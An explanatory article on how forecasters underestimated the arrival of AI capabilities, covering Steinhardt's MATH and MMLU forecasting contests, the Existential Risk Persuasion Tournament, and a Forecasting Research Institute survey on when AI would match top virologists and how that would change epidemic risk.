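# How forecasters underestimated the arrival of risk-relevant AI capabilities, from virology troubleshooting to cyber attack

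## What an AI capability forecast is, and when it counts as wrong

Over the winter of 2024–25, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated when AI would match a leading team of virologists at working out why laboratory experiments had failed. Most put the date after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

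An AI capability forecast is a probability, stated in advance, that AI systems will reach a given level of performance on a given test by a given time. That level is called a capability milestone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that several leading developers have safety frameworks that bring in stricter protocols once a model shows a particular dangerous capability. If the capability comes five years before anyone expected it, the protocols may not be ready. So it matters whether forecasters tend to expect capabilities too late or whether the virology case was bad luck. The two are hard to tell apart because a low probability on something that then happened can still have been reasonable, and even good forecasters will regularly have a list of milestones that came early.

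### Who forecasts, and how

The simplest method is a survey, in which researchers ask a chosen group of people for a date or a probability. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues, whose review for the research organisation RAND was largely drafted by language models and checked by RAND staff, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time to allow for adoption, and Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of framing.

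A forecasting tournament adds a reward for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the virology survey, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Rewards for accuracy work best when outcomes are known soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

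Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold keep questions open to the public and combine the answers as they come in, using a scoring rule or a market price. Their forecasts respond to news faster than a yearly survey. They do worse on distant dates, partly because traders' money stays locked up until the question resolves. A question resolves when its outcome is known and settles it under rules written beforehand. Those rules have to name something checkable, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' dates for human-level AI too early, since a narrow, checkable target is easier to hit than the broad idea behind it.

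In trend extrapolation, an analyst plots past results and extends the line, without needing a panel. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. An analyst can calculate when it would reach a week if the doubling continued. The method cannot be used to predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

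FRI usually recruits domain experts, who know a subject such as virology or machine learning, and superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Neither qualification is a perfect fit for AI milestones, because most experts have no scored record of predicting AI, and the superforecasters earned theirs on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, explains why it asks both groups in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says they might both be wrong, but published numbers give people in a policy dispute a starting point, as the Survey of Professional Forecasters has long done for inflation. He also concedes that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well, which is a problem for any estimate of catastrophe.

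The word "median" has two uses here. One participant's median date is the date by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The group median is the middle answer when all the participants' answers are put in order. If five people answer 2027, 2029, 2031, 2040 and 2090, the group median is 2031, while the mean is about 2043 because of the one very late answer. Taking the group median usually helps. In the XPT, it improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But it also hides the spread of answers, so a reader given only the 2031 median would not know that two of the five people expected the milestone before 2030.

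### From a test score to mass harm

Several more things have to happen before a high score on a virology test leads to an epidemic, and each has its own probability. The capability has to give people real uplift, meaning that they do better at the task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Someone has to attempt misuse, and the attempt has to succeed on a scale that kills many people.

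Forecasters can be right about one of these links and wrong about the next. A model might diagnose failed experiments on paper and still be little help to a novice at a laboratory bench, so the date of the test score and the size of the uplift need separate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also asked for forecasts of uplift. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a randomized trial by the organisation Active Site, which tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work.

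The virology survey tied the two ends of the chain together with a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else has happened. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Write M for the milestone and H for the epidemic:

P(H) = P(M) × P(H | M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(H | not M)

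A forecaster who expected M in the 2030s set P(M) too low for the years before that. The early arrival of M is not evidence for or against her P(H | M), which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. But if she held to her conditional probabilities, her overall P(H) was also too low.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish, for AI in general, between a capability existing, firms deploying it, and society changing as a result. They write that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 "may both be correct".

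### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a single forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the 2022 tournament superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Treating each figure as one forecaster's answer:

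- at 2.3%, the score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- at 8.6%, the score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are bad, though the second is somewhat better. Had AI missed gold, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, slightly favouring the 2.3% forecast. That forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance of gold was below about 5.5%. Gold was 3.7 times as likely under the expert's forecast (8.6 divided by 2.3), so a reader who began undecided between the two forecasters should now favour the expert by nearly four to one, which is real but far from conclusive evidence.

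Brier scores measure skill on rare events poorly. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct 5% already averages 0.0475, so even perfect foresight on such questions improves the score by less than a modest gain in skill on coin-flip questions. The logarithmic score, which is log p when an event given probability p happens, penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily and is often worth reporting as well.

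Calibration is a different property, which applies to a set of forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. To check calibration, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the Metaculus community's forecasts do so on a mixed set of questions.

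A single surprise cannot show poor calibration, because events given a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times. If a forecaster correctly assigns 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events, at least one of them will happen about nine times in ten. Singling out that event afterwards therefore does not show that her judgment was bad.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecast that gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. One that gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest looks worse on a calibration plot but is far more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope might be.

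### Surprises that share a cause

Several surprises are stronger evidence of bad forecasting than one, but usually by less than their number suggests. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones a 10% chance. If the milestones are unrelated and the forecasts are right, five or more will happen only about once in 600 tries, so seeing five would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Now suppose all ten milestones depend on whether one new training method works, which has a 10% chance. Then all ten will happen together one time in ten even if the forecasts are right, so they should be counted as a single surprise.

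Real cases lie between the two, and AI milestones are probably nearer the shared end, because a single new model can be run on a dozen tests in the week of its release. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which an organiser copies one event into two perfectly correlated ones. The event then counts for more in every forecaster's score, although the copy tests nothing new.

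Treating related questions as independent can make well-calibrated experts appear poorly calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) studied a method that weights experts by how well they handle questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The standard calibration test assumes those questions are independent. In simulations with related questions, it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the result for any particular expert depended on how the relation between questions was modelled. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions in this format can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

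The same discount applies to successful forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in 2024, assumes the same winner of the US presidential election in every answer about 2025. She has about a 50% chance of looking brilliant. Similarly, if someone expected very fast AI progress and a run of milestones then came early, their successful forecasts may all reflect one correct assumption.

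### The trap in arrival dates

Arrival-date questions ask when something will first happen, while fixed-date questions ask about the state of the world on a named day, such as the best score on a test at the end of June 2024. This difference can make unbiased forecasts appear biased.

If forecasters give each of ten milestones a median arrival date of 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and these numbers are exactly right, about two of the ten will have arrived by the end of 2026. An analyst who looks only at those two will see that both came years before the median date and wrongly conclude that the forecasters underestimate AI. About five of the ten will arrive after 2030, but the analyst can't observe those late arrivals in 2026.

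Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated this bias with 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each event's exact chance of happening by its deadline. When scored on the events resolved so far, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every checkpoint until the last deadline had passed. The effect also appears in real data. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the measured frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion could well be larger for AI milestones, because a much larger share of their deadlines may still be in the future.

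Adding a deadline to the question does not help until the deadline passes. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", an example from Paleka and colleagues, can resolve as yes at any time but as no only in 2036. The Olympiad question, in which participants forecast the year of a first gold medal, has the same weakness because only a win could resolve it early. Sorting forecasts afterwards by how soon the event came introduces the same bias, according to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026). Incentives may have the opposite effect, since Lehmann notes that impatient forecasters gain by shifting their answers towards early arrival, where rewards come sooner.

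Fixed-date questions avoid this problem because they resolve on the named day whether progress has been fast or slow. If only arrival dates are available, an analyst can set aside every question whose deadline has not passed. It is better if forecasters give a probability for each year, so that the analyst can compare the share of milestones that should have arrived by now with the share that did. If each of ten milestones had a 20% chance of arriving by now, two arrivals would match the forecast exactly. Good forecasters would see six or more arrivals about once in 160 times if the milestones are unrelated, and more often if they share a cause.

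Participants in the virology survey considered thirteen AI capability scenarios, and within months the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had met one and probably a second. If participants had given each scenario a 15% chance of being met that soon, they should have expected about two to be met. If they had given each a 1% chance, and those estimates were accurate, two or more would be met less than once in a hundred times, assuming the scenarios were unrelated.

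## 2021 to 2022: the first forecasting contests on AI progress, and how they resolved

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on AI progress. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had already commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Steinhardt's contest is easier to learn from because he asked about the same tests for every year and published the forecasts next to the results. All four questions also had fixed dates, so the results are free of the bias towards early arrivals.

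### The 2021 contest

Two of the tests became standard measures of language models. MATH consists of high-school competition problems that require a written answer instead of a choice from a list. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of them. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in specialist subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two tests were about vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what is happening in a video, and the CIFAR-10 question was about how well a system classifies images altered to fool it.

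Steinhardt found his forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool split across four dates, with larger payouts for later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, which works out to about $80 per person for each test, or $20 per question (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, so he could check how far off their central estimate was and whether they had considered the actual result at all likely.

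| Test | Central forecast for June 2022 | Best score on 30 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH forecast was too low by almost 38 points. The same forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so a score they had expected around 2025 arrived three years early. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that their forecasts were so high. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast, which worried him because he saw robustness as a safety property and the other three tests as measures of capability.

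The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. If the intervals had been sound and the four tests unrelated, two or more misses would happen about one time in 19, so the misses alone are fairly weak evidence of bad forecasting. The evidence is stronger because both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions, which would happen much less often with sound forecasts.

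The size of the MATH miss was partly bad luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. By Steinhardt's account, Minerva raised the record from about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasts for later years are a better test of whether the forecasters understood the pace of progress, because a day or a month's difference in timing affects them less.

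Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were not very good or not trying. Twenty dollars a question was a small incentive. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some intervals too narrow. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, put perhaps a 40% chance on his 90% interval including the MMLU result if he could have entered a wider distribution. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

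Better pay and better software would probably not have made the MATH forecast accurate, because a second group that had both also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used software that let them enter any distribution they liked. They put 50.3% at about their 75th percentile, which meant they saw only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be higher. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

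Steinhardt also suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than Hypermind. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin, because nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance. He based his suspicion on his own surprise, his sense that he expected faster progress than most colleagues, and his memory of at least one person telling his group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

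### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt entered the contest himself. He and his research group spent an hour on forecasts for June 2023, and he published the numbers with his reasoning. His forecasts could then be compared with the Metaculus community's from the same date and with those of the Hypermind forecasters, who could revise their answers until mid-August.

The best scores on 30 June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the second from OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own distributions. He had expected slightly too much on MATH and somewhat too little on MMLU, but neither result was a surprise. The Metaculus forecast was similar and, in his judgment, slightly better. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution. Its median for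 MMLU in July 2022 had been 72.5%. Steinhardt had said publicly that this looked too low, because he calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

He listed the ways a score could improve and guessed how much each would add. For MATH he allowed about 5 points for more training on mathematical data, 3 to 5 for better prompting, and 8 for a better way of choosing among a model's several attempts at an answer, with smaller or less likely gains from larger and better-trained models. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. When he checked the list a year later, he found that most of the items had contributed, but that he had forgotten larger models would also be trained on more data. He could also use the list to see where he had been right for the wrong reason, which he could not have done with only a single number.

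Some people had better information than these forecasters. One participant in the Hypermind contest commented under Steinhardt's 2023 post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters who rely on published results are predicting when companies will announce progress, and some of that progress has already happened.

The 2023 results also settled the original MATH forecasts for later years, because a record cannot go down. The record of 69.6% in June 2023 was already above the 31% that the 2021 forecasters had expected for 2024 and the 52% they had expected for 2025, so all four of their central forecasts for MATH were too low. These misses are better described as one error than as four, because someone who assumes too slow a rate of progress will be too low in every later year. But they show that the unlucky date in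 2022 does not fully explain the underestimate.

Later writers have sometimes treated the two rounds as one. Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. That fits the Hypermind forecasts for 2022 but not the second round, in which Steinhardt and Metaculus were both about right. Steinhardt also revised his view of the experts, because he decided that he had judged them the year before on remarks in hallway conversations. When they had to write down numbers, with a little money at stake, they seemed to do better than the generalists. He acknowledged a possible selection effect, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be more likely to get it right.

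### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That comparison between experts and generalists drew on a much larger exercise. FRI's tournament, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022, with questions on AI, biological weapons and pandemics, nuclear war, and climate. Of its 169 participants, 80 were experts, of whom 32 worked on AI, and the other 89 were superforecasters. (Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, has these two totals the other way round, but the same summary counts 88 superforecasters answering a single question.)

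In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants also received training that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomized trial. Even so, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 32 AI experts may well have expected faster progress than AI researchers in general, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what a random sample of the field would have predicted.

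Each participant began by forecasting alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. In the next stage, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated the questions before submitting new forecasts. Analysts can therefore compare participants' forecasts from before and after they heard from the other group.

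For outcomes in 2024 and 2030, FRI promised prizes for accuracy once the answers were known. That would not work for a question about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those whose predictions of the others' answers came closest received the best scores. Reciprocal scoring was one response to the slow feedback that Karger and colleagues had identified as a problem for tournaments on extreme risks. FRI also offered prizes for well-argued written explanations.

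Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who are good at predicting other careful forecasters are also good at predicting the world. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

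Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later recalled that people were putting in less effort by the time the mixed teams met, and one doubted that comment threads suited such complicated disagreements.

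On MATH, however, the superforecasters changed their minds between the first and last stages. Their initial forecasts, made around July, put the 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 at only 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Many had probably not heard about Minerva yet, or had run out of time to take it into account. By October their forecasts were much higher. Published results seem to have influenced them more than argument did. In a written explanation, one participant cited Steinhardt's first round as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

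### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. (The count of 172 probably includes each date as a separate question. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, for example, quotes a single item that asks about spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.) For four AI outcomes, the institute reported the probability each group had given to what happened. One of the four involved QuALITY, a test made up of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

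| Question | Type | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | Fixed-date (2024) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | Fixed-date (2024) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best QuALITY score | Fixed-date (2024) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold, won in July 2025 | Arrival-date | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question.

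How bad the misses were depends on what the percentages mean. For the three test scores, they are most naturally read as the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one. On that reading, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was close to ideal. Their figures for MATH and MMLU put the results around the top quarter of what they expected, which is unremarkable for any one question. The superforecasters' figures put those two results in the top tenth, which is a larger error, though both would still have fallen within a 90% interval with 5% on each side. These misses are much milder than Hypermind's in 2022. The XPT forecasters could revise their answers until the end of October 2022, four months after Google published Minerva's result, and they still guessed low.

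The Olympiad figure is the most striking, but it comes from the only question that asked for an arrival date, and that question could have resolved by 2025 only with a win. Without that question, the averages rise to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. The experts remain ahead by a similar ratio, so their lead does not depend on it.

These results are evidence for favouring the AI experts over the superforecasters on questions about AI. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, the experts gave it between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were unrelated, those ratios could be multiplied to give about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But the same improvements in language models lie behind all four. If they amounted to a single surprise, the ratio would be about three to one, and the truth is probably nearer to that. Steinhardt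 had ranked the two groups the same way in August 2023, before the 2024 questions resolved, by comparing their forecasts with the latest ones on Metaculus.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and two simple rules

These forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, which suggests that they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

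The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Each question had its own domain experts, but both groups may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. If so, the AI experts' better record is partly luck, because their field happened to move fast. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, and the AI experts may well have had real insight. Correcting every forecast from the tournament for pessimism about technology would have made the climate forecasts worse.

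Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups among them was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

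Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group median outperformed individuals by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a no-change rule is very hard to beat on such questions. But the rule would be a poor guide to AI progress. In the summer of 2022, it would have predicted that the MATH record would still be 50.3% in June 2023, which was 19 points too low.

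Trend extrapolation would also have forecast MATH scores poorly. A straight line through the records of August 2021 and June 2022 passes 90% by June 2023, more than 20 points too high. A line drawn the day before Minerva's release would have been almost flat. FRI's finding describes the rules' performance across the whole set of questions, and it gives no reason to think that a line through two or three scores would have done better than the experts on AI. But it suggests that a panel should see the simple extrapolation before answering, so that anyone who departs from it has to explain why.

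Participants' accuracy had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of long-run catastrophe. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, which will do little to restore their standing on AI.

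## Winter 2024–25: experts forecast when AI would match a team of virologists

The domain experts who beat the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament worked on AI. For its survey on AI and biological risk, FRI recruited experts in biology and biosecurity instead. It asked them when language models would reach certain results in biology, and how much more likely a deadly epidemic would be if they did. Their training helped mainly with the second question. For the first, they had to rely largely on what others had published about the models, most of which was reassuring at the end of 2024.

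### The evidence in late 2024

In a 2023 exercise, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. But they had no comparison group, so they could not tell how far the students would have got with a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) took the danger seriously but called the risks largely speculative and asked for studies that compared the models' help with that of the internet alone.

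RAND and OpenAI each published such a study in 2024. RAND recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and of language models. It randomly assigned groups to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, then scored their attack plans. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed both studies. It also noted that the AI company Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but had not published enough detail to show whether the effect was significant.

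A study can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the effect is fairly large. One that splits 100 people evenly into two groups and uses the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group. It would miss smaller effects more often. RAND's study had fewer than half as many people and compared teams rather than individuals, so it could have missed even larger effects.

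The two studies also measured whether a model helped people to plan, while the milestone in FRI's survey was based on the virology test, which measured how well a model could diagnose failed experiments by itself. And GPT-4 was already 21 months old when the survey began. A biologist could accept both studies' results and still have little idea how a 2025 model would do on the virology test.

Peppin and colleagues published their review in December 2024, when FRI's survey opened. They concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological harm. They argued that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, a well-equipped laboratory and practical skill. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access, and knew of no study linking better information to success in the later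 steps. A US government commission on biotechnology had similarly concluded in January 2024 that language models offered would-be attackers nothing beyond what was on the internet.

That was a defensible reading of the evidence on the models of the time, and Peppin and colleagues said more work was needed to understand how future models might raise the risk. Their advice on where to look for danger now looks weaker. They wanted researchers to concentrate on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, noting that general models still had trouble beating specialised ones. Four months later, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, matched the virologists.

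Many virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* had similar doubts. They were sceptical of how well AI performed in their own research, and even more doubtful that general-purpose models could help a novice write a detailed experimental plan. Many also said that they were unsure and expected their views to change as the technology matured. Some biosecurity specialists were much more worried. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* wrote that narrow AI tools already posed significant risks and called for urgent action. The same contributor thought that only a small number of experts worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the overlap between AI and biology. If so, most of the people FRI could recruit were new to AI, biology or both.

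Later evidence conflicts with the 2024 results, at least for work done on a computer. Scale AI ran the study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and university researchers. It reports that novices with language models consistently outperformed novices who had only internet search, and did better than trained experts on several benchmarks. FRI's respondents had no comparable evidence when they made their forecasts.

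### Who answered

FRI collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, as TIME reported. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the results that July in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

The 46 experts came from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of these, 27 (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. Most (78%) had a doctorate. Their most common fields were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). The other 22 respondents were superforecasters.

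FRI invited about 1,500 experts and warned them that the survey would take 5 to 15 hours, according to the forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*. About 3% finished it. The post argues that readers should not change their views much based on this sample, since people who spend a day or two on a survey about engineered epidemics may be unusually worried about them.

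This is a good objection to the risk estimates, which could well be higher than a typical biologist's, but a weaker one to the conclusion that experts expected the milestone too late. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or volunteer for a long survey on the subject, have probably followed AI more closely than most biologists. If they thought the milestone was years away, the 97% who did not answer may well have thought it was even further away. This is a guess, because nobody has the non-respondents' forecasts, but the interviews with the virologists also suggest it.

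### What counted as matching the virologists

One of FRI's thirteen scenarios was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Another concerned the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. The VCT has 322 questions on what went wrong in virology experiments.

To meet the VCT condition, AI had to do as well as the best of five teams of virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute writes of AI "matching" the top team in its main findings and "outperforming" it in the caption to its chart of arrival dates, but the difference would matter only if the scores were almost equal. Comparing AI with the best team rather than an average one matters more. If team scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one team in eight would reach.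 Press reports described a different standard. TIME wrote that AI could outperform "PhD-level virologists", but a model could beat most individual virologists and still score below the best team.

Respondents gave the probability of an epidemic in 2028 on the assumption that the result came in the first quarter of 2026. One caption from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) refers to the evaluation being "performed" in that quarter, while an FRI memo that shares the study's title refers to results "achieved" then. A model that passed in 2025 clearly satisfies the first wording, since it would pass again in early 2026. Read strictly, the second wording requires the first success to come in that quarter. FRI was presumably asking about the same situation both times, in which AI had the ability by early 2026 and had about two more years to affect the risk.

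The condition specifies only a model's score, so respondents had to judge who would have access to the model and how much it would help those users. They may also have treated an early pass as a sign of fast AI progress in general. An expert who expected the milestone in 2033 but had to imagine it in 2026 could reasonably suppose that AI in 2028 would also be better at many other things than she had expected. Her answer would then include the risk from those abilities as well as from troubleshooting.

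### When they expected it

Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. For the VCT, the median respondent's date was after 2030. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the announcement of the study, reports that both the experts and the superforecasters predicted that the capabilities would not emerge until at least 2030. On this evidence, knowing virology did not give the experts the advantage that working on AI seems to have given the AI experts in 2022. The comparison between the two groups is rough, though, because both would fit that description even if one group's typical date was 2031 and the other's was 2038.

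"Most" also allows for a minority who expected the VCT result before 2030. Even for the majority, a median date does not show how likely they thought an early arrival was. Suppose that in January 2025 a respondent put her median at January 2032 and thought the milestone had the same chance of arriving each year if it had not arrived already. That chance would be 9.4% a year, or about 2.4% for the first three months. If she instead expected models to improve steadily towards a level that was still far off, she would have given the first three months a much smaller chance.

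Some of the error probably arose because the forecasters did not know current AI performance. SecureBio was testing AI systems on the VCT while FRI was collecting forecasts, but the forecasters did not know this. Their dates therefore combine a guess about how good models already were with a guess about how fast they would improve. FRI could have separated the two by also asking forecasters to estimate the best score at the time of the survey.

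### How much risk they attached to it

The median expert put the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. Several other AI capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. TIME attributed these numbers to the "average" respondent, but they are medians.

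FRI's chart of six of the thirteen scenarios includes a 95% confidence interval around each median, which shows how much the median might change with another sample of similar experts. The interval does not show how much the experts disagreed or how unsure each of them was, and both of those ranges could be much wider.

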